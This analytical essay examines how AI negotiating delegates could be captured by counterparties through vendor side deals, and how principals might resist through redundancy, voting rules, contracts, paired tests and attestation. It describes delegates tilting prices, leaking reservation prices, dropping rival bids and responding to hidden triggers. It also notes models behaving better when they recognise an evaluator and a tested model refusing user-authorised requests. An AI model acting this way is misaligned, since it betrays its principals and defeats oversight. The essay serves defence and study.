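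Many large companies already buy from several developers. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* describes a survey of 100 executives in which 81% were testing or using at least three families of models. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. But a company that uses one model for programming and another for contracts still has only one delegate in each negotiation.

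Because there are so few suppliers, one side deal can affect thousands of unrelated principals. Correlated capture occurs when many delegates are captured at once because they share a vendor, model, data source or host. Negotiating apps with different names may run on the same model, and different models may run in the same data centre.

Both sides of a negotiation can also end up with the same supplier. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 29%, 20% and 13% of cloud spending. If two parties chose their clouds independently and in those proportions, the chance that both would pick the same one of these three would be about 14% (0.29² + 0.20² + 0.13²). If they chose independently among eight equally popular model developers, the chance of picking the same one would be one in eight, and higher if some developers were more popular than others.

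In the property sale, a vendor serving both sides might know that the seller would accept 13 million and the buyer would pay 14 million. It could secure the whole difference for whichever side paid it more. A vendor that wants to keep both customers has a good reason to stay neutral. But the seller cannot rule out sharing a vendor by choosing carefully, because the buyer might choose the same one.

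### Three delegates and one shared cause

Suppose a principal asks three delegates whether to accept a proposed deal and follows the majority. Each has a 10% chance of being captured, and the three chances are independent. The chance that at least two are captured is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%, which is much better than 10%.

Now suppose that half of each delegate's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a common host, that captures all three at once 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each delegate has a separate 5.3% chance of capture, which keeps its total at 10%, and the chance that at least two are captured is 0.8%. The overall chance of a captured majority is then 5% plus 95% of 0.8%, or about 5.8%. Using five delegates instead of three would lower the chance from 2.8% to 0.9% if they were independent, but only from 5.8% to 5.1% with the shared cause, and adding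 more delegates could not bring it below 5%.

Delegates can also fail together without any single event that captures them all. Engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a particular input. If two programs are picked at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance is

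P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If some inputs are hard for everyone, failures cluster on them, and two programs fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

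For capture, the counterparty plays the role that the input plays in software failure. Suppose nine out of ten counterparties could each capture 5% of vendors, while the tenth, a powerful government or a huge customer, could capture 55%. The average is still 10%, but two randomly chosen vendors are both captured 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if captures were independent. Against the powerful counterparty, a majority of three vendors is captured 57% of the time, slightly more often than the 55% for a single vendor. Eckhardt and Lee showed the same effect in software. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding versions makes a majority vote worse.

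They also showed how misleading the assumption of independence can be. In one of their invented cases, five versions would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion if they had failed independently, but seventeen were needed because some inputs were harder than others.

### How often separately made programs make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of independence, an experiment from 1984. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it, and then ran on a million more.

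Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 tests with multiple failures. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

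Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They studied only one small problem. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot demonstrate independence when failures are extremely rare, as they are in the most reliable systems. Similarly, a principal that has never caught a vendor in a side deal has no data on how often two would be captured together.

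Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A principal that hires the three best vendors may therefore get less varied errors than one that hires three mediocre vendors.

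In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. In a later test, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

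None of these studies measured capture. A bribe to one vendor doesn't affect a competitor's model, even if the two models make similar mistakes. But shared mistakes suggest overlapping training data, through which someone could plant a preference in several models at once. They also mean that a loyal delegate may overlook a bad clause that a captured one has let through.

### Why everyone may choose the same vendor anyway

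Each principal has a reason to pick the best vendor, even if the group would be better off with more variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) demonstrated this with two firms that hire from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

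If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice, but if each makes its own independent ranking, the second firm often gets its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, yet leave both worse off than if neither had used it, even without a bribe or breakdown.

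A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculated a limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concluded that the shared algorithm did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But neither model includes a counterparty that can pay the algorithm's owner. When a counterparty can do so, each principal that joins a popular vendor makes that vendor more valuable to capture, and the other customers bear part of the added risk.

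### How to bribe a committee for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that three people can cost much less to bribe than one. In its example, a developer wants to buy a green area that belongs to three neighbours, who decide by majority vote. Each neighbour would lose, say, 10,000 from the sale at the developer's price. The developer offers each of them 1 for voting yes, plus 10,000 if that vote is decisive.

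Each neighbour then reasons as follows:

1. If the other two vote the same way, my vote changes nothing, so I may as well vote yes and collect 1.
2. If the other two split, my yes vote approves the sale and costs me 10,000, but I receive 10,001.

All three vote yes because that is better in either case. The sale passes three to none, so no single vote is decisive. The developer pays 3 in total, and the neighbours lose 30,000.

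The scheme works only if the developer knows how everyone voted. If the votes are secret, the developer sees only the result and has to promise at least two neighbours the full 10,000 each, which raises the price from 3 to about 20,000. Requiring unanimity also defeats the scheme, because every yes vote is then decisive and the price is 30,000. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps promises and that the neighbours cannot make binding agreements with each other.

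Public voting has an advantage too, because voters can punish a representative who votes badly. If that punishment is heavy, the briber must compensate the representative for it whether or not the vote was decisive, so capture is no longer almost free.

Unlike the neighbours, the vendors on a panel of AI delegates don't suffer from their customer's bad deal, but they do fear exposure. If the blame would fall on the panel as a whole, each vendor can tell itself that the deal would have gone through anyway. But if the principal records every vote and can hold each vendor responsible for its own, the counterparty has to compensate at least two vendors for the risk of exposure.

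The principal should therefore see every vote and hide them all from the counterparty. A bribed vendor can always prove how it voted by showing its logs, but it can't prove that its vote was decisive without the other vendors' votes. A host that served the whole panel could supply those votes, so the principal would do better to use separate hosts and count the votes on its own computer.

The delegates should also answer at the same time. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, studied a briber who openly offers small sums to a large majority of members. Each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass without their vote. They found that open voting, voting one after another and larger committees all make capture cheaper, while stricter majorities and more varied members make it more expensive. *A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that extra members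 raise the price, but in its model each member's vote is decisive. So adding a fourth and fifth vendor to a panel that decides by simple majority could make the panel easier to buy.

In practice, the briber has to make these strange offers to several companies, any of which could report them. Dal Bó's result is better read as a warning that a majority vote does not guarantee protection against capture than as a forecast of what vendors will charge.

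### Four ways to combine vendors

The table below uses the earlier chances of capture, with and without the shared cause. It also assumes that each loyal delegate mistakenly rejects 5% of good deals, independently of the other delegates. Because shared mistakes are common, the real figures for three delegates would probably be closer to those for one.

| Rule | Bad deal approved, independent capture | Bad deal approved, half from a shared cause | Good deals wrongly rejected | Vendors that learn the reservation price |
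|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| One of three, chosen at random | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 3 |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 3 |
| One negotiates, another checks | 1.0% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 1 or 2 |

**Majority rule** makes the fewest mistakes about good deals and keeps working if one vendor is down. Its main drawback is that it makes leaks more likely, and a leak can't be reversed by outvoting the vendor responsible, as a bad recommendation can. If each vendor has a 2% chance of leaking the reservation price, giving it to three of them raises the chance of a leak to almost 6%. A government that can read just one vendor's messages can learn the price without influencing the vote.

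Requiring all three delegates to approve is the best protection against signing a bad deal, but it is slow. The delegates would turn down about one good deal in seven, or pass it to a person who has to find time to decide. One captured delegate can also block any agreement, which is useful to a rival bidder or a state that benefits from delay. The chance that at least one of the three is captured is 27% if they are independent and 19% with the shared cause.

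Choosing a vendor at random makes new side deals less profitable, but it doesn't change the average chance of capture if vendors are already captured when the principal chooses. If one vendor wants 400,000 in advance to give the buyer a 1 million discount, the buyer gains 600,000 when the seller is certain to use that vendor. If the seller picks one of three at random, the discount is worth only about 333,000 on average, so the buyer would expect to lose money. The buyer could instead promise to pay only if the seller picks that vendor, but would need a deal with all three vendors to be sure of the discount. The seller also has to choose late and keep the choice quiet, and may sometimes get a weaker negotiator.

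Using a second vendor as a checker is common in engineering. Knight and Leveson mention an Airbus aircraft in which two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed too much. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe action to take when their programs disagreed. A negotiator usually has one too, because the principal can wait and ask a person unless the deadline is only an hour away.

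The checker doesn't have to know the reservation price. It can compare the proposed terms with recent sales and competing offers, provided it gets that information directly rather than through the delegate. It will miss small biases in the terms. If similar properties vary by 10% in price, 13 million for a property worth 14 million could pass as ordinary. The checker should also come from a different company and be at least as capable as the negotiator. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, this overrated models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company.

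For an ordinary sale, a checker seems the best trade-off of the four, because it removes most of the independent risk without giving three companies the principal's secrets. A treaty might justify unanimous approval, since a year's delay may be better than a bad clause that lasts for decades. In both cases, using vendors that have little in common matters more than using many of them.

### Open-weight models as a second opinion

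A principal that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to trust a host. Nobody else can change the model between a test and a negotiation, and the principal can repeat a test thousands of times without the developer knowing. The OECD also credits open models with reducing dependence on a few suppliers. But inspecting the weights doesn't reveal a planted loyalty.

Many open-weight models with different names are also derived from the same model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Products from three different companies could all be versions of Qwen, with whatever preferences Qwen had when the companies copied it.

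In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party called Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They warned that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system would take six months.

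The committees' Republican leaders make a reasonable case about dependence. They also warn that a model carries its developers' priorities, but their main examples concern hacking and the copying of American models, not advice that favours a Chinese counterparty. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven. Both sides have a stake, since each government wants the world to use its own country's models.

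*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes one of the report's recommendations, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components inside a product. Such a list would help principals whatever they think of China, because a principal could check whether its three vendors had all started from the same model.

A model's nationality matters most when the counterparty has influence over the model's developer. A European company negotiating with a Chinese state firm has reason to avoid a panel of only Qwen derivatives, and one negotiating with the US government has reason to avoid relying only on American hosts. In either case, the company could pair a hosted American model with a Chinese open-weight model run on its own computers and require both to approve the deal.

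## Legal duties, contracts and tests meant to keep an AI vendor loyal

Many principals will hire one vendor and have to trust it. People who rely on a single human delegate can at least turn to the law of agency, under which an agent's duty of loyalty requires acting only for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent cannot bill the principal for the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Because the duty is general, the principal doesn't have to foresee and forbid every trick.

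### Why agency law fits software badly

An agency relationship starts when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything and has no money to pay a penalty. The law treats it as an instrument of the person using it, according to Stanford HAI.

The vendor does have money and can sign agreements, but Stanford HAI thinks courts are unlikely to treat it as the user's agent, because the user doesn't directly control what the vendor does. Suppose a user asks for an item costing less than $500, and the software finds it at $450 and $425 but buys the $450 one because the vendor has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The software's user has an item within budget, may never learn of the $425 offer, and has no obvious claim if they do.

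*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026 and found that none of the vendors accepted a duty of loyalty. In their terms, the companies warned users that answers might be wrong, told them not to rely on the product for professional advice, and capped their own liability. Paid plans generally offered more usage under the same legal terms. OpenAI's agreement for business customers went further, stating that the company and the customer are not each other's agents.

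Vendors that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often accept a limited role as the firm's agent, because firms have reason to avoid vendors that refuse it. Under a 1961 American ruling, *United States v. Kovel*, the confidentiality between lawyer and client can extend to an outsider who works as the lawyer's agent, so using a vendor that refuses the role could put that confidentiality at risk. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are a market choice that could change. But law firms are expert, repeat customers, and a homeowner selling one property has much less influence over a vendor's terms.

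An application maker can also promise loyalty in its own contract, even if the model's developer promises nothing. The application maker would then be responsible for a model it did not train and whose weights it may be unable to inspect.

American law gives users one protection that vendors generally cannot remove by contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted, a person who makes a mistake in an electronic transaction may be able to undo the transaction if the system offered no chance to confirm or correct it. This could help someone whose agent ordered twelve laptops instead of one, but not a seller who confirmed a price of 13 million without knowing that the buyer would have paid 14 million.

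### Stanford's four obligations

In its August 2026 brief, Stanford HAI proposes that Congress create the missing duty by statute. The duty would bind both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users, and it would include at least four obligations:

1. They would disclose any significant commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
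2. They would not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Booking a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper and better-reviewed one would be a breach.
3. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
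4. They would get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The rule about data may matter most in a negotiation, because it covers the client's reservation price. Stanford HAI compares the rule to the one for lawyers, who breach their duty if they trade shares on a client's information, whether or not the client loses anything. The seller's AI vendor would therefore be in breach if it told the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept, even if the seller still got a good price.

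Stanford HAI regards disclosure as useful but insufficient. The coin-jar experiments showed that people often discount a conflicted adviser's advice too little. With an AI agent, the user may also never see the options the agent rejected, and so has nothing to discount. Some users let their agents accept a website's terms and conditions without asking, so a human might never read a disclosure in those terms.

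The proposed duty is deliberately narrow. A company would owe it only while an agent under its control was using authority the user had delegated, and only for that task. It is modeled on the American pension law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Stanford HAI would start with industries such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. It doesn't expect users' lawsuits to be enough, since users can't see most breaches and each loses little. It therefore also wants companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency.

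The proposal would leave several routes to capture open. It names developers and deployers, which leaves out a cloud host that only supplies computers and a contractor that only grades answers. A government's threat to withhold a licence is not a commercial relationship, so a vendor might not have to disclose it. The word "materially" could also exempt a tilt of 0.1% on each deal, even if the total came to millions. The brief is about consumers, so the proposal would not protect a ministry that used an AI delegate to negotiate a treaty.

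### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June 2026. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers. The platform would have to admit outside agents on fair terms, which bears on disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. Companies would have to register with the FTC before offering such agents.

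Under the draft, an agent must not act in ways that benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It must keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It cannot pass its authority to another company's system without the user's specific permission. No contract, terms of service or click-through agreement can waive these duties.

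The draft's self-dealing clause does not mention the vendor, which is the party that gains from a side deal. The clause forbids conduct that benefits the agent, but the draft defines the agent as software, which gains nothing. Adding "or its provider" would close the gap, though the gap may not matter much because a court could still find that a tilted deal caused foreseeable harm or went against the user's expectations.

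The draft also makes a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. That standard fits thousands of slightly overpriced purchases better than a single very valuable corrupt deal, which might not count as a pattern.

When the FTC sets a fine, it would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. This addresses a weakness in the earlier arithmetic, where a vendor could lose at most 5 billion however many deals it tilted. Suppose the vendor gains 1,000 per deal and has a 5% chance of exposure. A fine of 20,000 per user cancels the expected gain whether it tilts a hundred deals or a million, as long as the vendor can pay the total.

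Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the official record of its introduction, lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The bill is not law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It could be reintroduced in the next Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported in November that Warner's party, which had just won both chambers, was preparing new AI legislation.

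### Objections to a duty of loyalty

A loyal agent may cost its user more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects Warner's duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and user profiles and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who can't afford a subscription might lose a free assistant that was mildly biased but still useful. Registration and record-keeping are also harder for a start-up than for Google, so the duties could leave users with fewer vendors.

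Another objection is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may want exactly the revenue that loyalty to users rules out. Stanford HAI replies that companies in health care and finance have both kinds of duty, and that the duty to the patient or client sometimes comes first. This seems legally right, because directors must obey statutes while pursuing profit. But a vendor as short of revenue as Practice Fusion was would still be strongly tempted to interpret its duty narrowly.

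The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for the disclosure of ties that might affect an endorsement's credibility, so existing law may be enough. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) argues for a fiduciary duty but accepts that consumer law gives enforcers a number of tools. However, the FTC's AI cases from 2024 that Stanford HAI cites concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", and not hidden incentives. Competition is also limited, because it punishes a disloyal vendor only if customers notice, and the participants in Project Deal didn't notice when they had a weaker agent.

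Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone could verify an agent's loyalty. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) points out that no reliable record of why an agent acted is available today. An honest mistake about what the user wanted can look just like self-preferencing, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. The number of companies involved makes this worse, because after a bad deal the developer can blame the system prompt, the application maker can blame the weights, and both can blame the host.

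Owens and Law answer that if companies cannot ensure their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release the agents. This goes too far, since human brokers are useful even though nobody can read their minds. The law deals with brokers partly by banning conduct that investigators can check. English courts make a fiduciary hand over a secret commission without asking whether it changed the advice, and a duty on vendors could work the same way. A payment from the buyer to the seller's vendor would be a breach whatever the model's weights contained. Biases that nobody paid for, such as a model's preference for its own maker, would be harder to deal with.

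Goodman also worries about the FTC as the enforcer, because it became less independent in 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. If a foreign company were negotiating with the US government, the agency that registers loyal agents would answer to the other side.

### Terms a principal can demand

A large customer can write its own protections into a contract without waiting for Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. Those terms mainly concern accidents and attacks. To guard against side deals, a principal would also want terms about money, changes and audits:

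| What the vendor agrees to | Breach it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither it, its staff nor its suppliers will accept anything from a party with an interest in the negotiation | A payment, shareholding or promised contract, if someone finds it | An unspoken hope of future business |
| It will give notice before changing the model, system prompt, filters or host | A switch to a weaker model, or a new instruction to close quickly | A bias that was there from the start |
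| An auditor chosen by the principal may inspect its accounts, prompts and training records | Money from the counterparty, an edited prompt, suspicious training examples | A bribe paid privately to an engineer |
| The principal will receive every message and offer, complete and with times | An early concession, or a reservation price given away in the conversation | A leak through another channel |
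| It will promptly report incidents and unauthorised changes | An employee's secret edit | Anything it hasn't noticed or may not lawfully mention |
| It will hand over whatever it gains from a side deal | Nothing by itself, but it removes the profit | Gains that nobody discovers |

These terms work better together. A ban on payments is hard to enforce without access to the accounts, and an auditor who finds a suspicious payment needs the logs to see which negotiations it might have affected. The logs are more reliable if messages pass through the principal's own server on the way to the vendor. Otherwise the vendor could leave a rival bid out of both the negotiation and the record, and the bidder would have the only copy.

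Having to repay the gain does not by itself deter a side deal. If a vendor takes 200,000 from the buyer and has a 5% chance of discovery, repayment costs it only 10,000 on average. To remove the expected profit, the contract would have to make the vendor repay twenty times what it took. English and American courts may refuse to enforce so large a sum if they consider it a penalty, so deterrence has to come from fines, prosecution or lost customers. A repayment clause is still worth having because the principal can recover the money without proving what a loyal delegate would have obtained.

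A vendor also cannot promise to reveal a government order that the law forbids it to disclose. A contract can require the vendor to report every order it lawfully can, but a customer who receives no report still can't rule out a secret order.

Only large customers are likely to get audit rights. Others could rely on certification. Under Warner's draft, independent bodies could certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply. The draft excludes any body that one provider owns or that gets most of its revenue from one provider. But vendors could still choose and pay their certifiers, the arrangement that led auditors of Indian factories to underreport pollution.

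### Testing a delegate in pairs

Greenwood tested whether a model keeps to a written contract of loyalty by giving GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a set of fiduciary duties and then 47 requests. In one, a shopper wanted a 55-inch television for under $800, and according to the prompt, the model had an affiliate deal paying a 3% commission on certain sales. The model could pass by recommending the best set on its merits and mentioning the deal, or by leaving out the sets that paid commission and explaining why.

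The conflict-of-interest check applied in only three of the 47 cases, and GPT-4o mini passed it in all three. A model that gave in to the commission 60% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of doing the same. The conflict was also explicit in the prompt, and a vendor with a secret side deal would be unlikely to disclose it. In the overall grading, the model fell short on seven of 40 consumer requests, sometimes because it refused to do things the user had authorised.

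A paired test can detect a bias that nobody has disclosed. The tester has the seller's delegate sell the same property twice, with the same reservation price and the same script for the buyer. In one run the buyer is a company that might have paid the vendor, and in the other it is a company with no reason to pay. The tester repeats this with many properties and averages the price differences. If the delegate is loyal, the average should be close to zero.

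The two buyers must be equally attractive in every other way. A seller might reasonably accept a slightly lower price from a buyer with better credit, so the tester could state that both will pay in cash on the same day. The tester should also run the pairs in random order and clear the delegate's memory between them.

The delegate's results will vary even if it is loyal, because a model can respond differently to the same message. The number of pairs needed is approximately

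*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *δ*)²

Here *δ* is the average tilt the tester wants to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the paired differences, which measures how much they vary by chance. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the share of tests that a loyal delegate would fail. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so a delegate with a tilt of *δ* goes undetected one time in five.

If *σ* is 5% of the price and *δ* is 1%, the tester needs (2.8 × 5)² = 196 pairs. Software could run that many in an afternoon. The earlier comparison of estate agents needed about 1,600 sales in each group to detect the same tilt, because the homes differed and prices varied more.

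### When the tilt is rare

The number of pairs needed is proportional to the square of *σ*/*δ*, so halving the tilt quadruples it. This makes rare capture very hard to find. Suppose the delegate tilts the price by 1% in only one case in a hundred and the tester doesn't know which. The average tilt is then 0.01%, and the test needs (2.8 × 500)² = 1.96 million pairs. If the delegate tilts only one deal in 100,000, the number rises to about two trillion.

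A tester who can guess what triggers the tilt does much better. If the tilt appears only when a particular company is the buyer, 196 pairs with that company's name are enough. Checking 100 possible triggers is also manageable. At the 5% level, 100 tests would produce about five false alarms, so the tester would need a stricter threshold and roughly 470 pairs per trigger, or 47,000 in total. This approach would fail if the trigger were a secret phrase that only the real buyer knows.

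A very large tilt, such as a price 30% below its twin, is six standard deviations out and would stand out in a single pair. But the loss of 1 million on a 14-million property is only about 7%, a gap that could arise by chance in one pair, so a careful counterparty can take a large sum without leaving an obvious outlier.

For rare, high-value bargains, the principal's own record is almost useless as a test. A state that signs five treaties a year would need 39 years to collect 196 pairs, even if every treaty had a match to compare it with. The state has to rely on simulated negotiations, which have two problems that more pairs cannot solve. The model may recognise the simulation and behave better, as some models did when Zeng and Rudzicz mentioned an evaluator. A counterparty that cares about one treaty can also wait until the tests are over and then pay an employee to change the system prompt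 for a day.

A paired test can also miss a leak. If the vendor secretly passes the seller's reservation price to the real buyer, the scripted buyer in a simulation never receives it, so the test prices look fair. The seller can reduce this risk by withholding the true figure from the delegate. A seller who will accept 13 million could tell the delegate to bring back any offer below 13.6 million for approval. If the buyer then stops at exactly 13.6 million, the seller has some reason to suspect a leak, though a skilled buyer might have guessed the figure.

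### Proving which model ran

Testing is of limited use if the vendor can run one model for the tester and another for the negotiation. Technical attestation addresses this with a special chip in the host's server, and usually works like this:

1. After testing, the auditor calculates a hash, or identifying code, for the approved model and its software, and gives it to the principal.
2. When the host starts the system, a protected part of the chip calculates the hash of whatever the server has actually loaded.
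3. The principal sends a random number. The chip signs that number and the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer, so the host can't forge the answer or reuse an old one.
4. The principal's software checks the signature, compares the two hashes, and sends the negotiating instructions only if they match.

Some of these chips also encrypt the data in memory while the model runs, which makes it harder for the host's staff, or a government that orders them to help, to read a reservation price.

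As with Banerjee and Aarne's hash check, a match does not show that the model is loyal, and it covers only the parts included in the hash. If the hash leaves out the message filter, for example, the filter can drop a rival's bid even when the hash matches.

Identity credentials are even weaker evidence of loyalty. Stanford HAI wants agents to carry digital credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. These would help a bank or a shop decide whether to deal with the agent, but a captured agent could still present valid credentials.

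Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which holds or once held the keys. A flaw in the chip or a stolen key would let a host sign a false answer. That risk is remote for an ordinary property sale, but a government negotiating with the manufacturer's home state would have to take it more seriously, as Crypto AG's customers should have done with their cipher machines.
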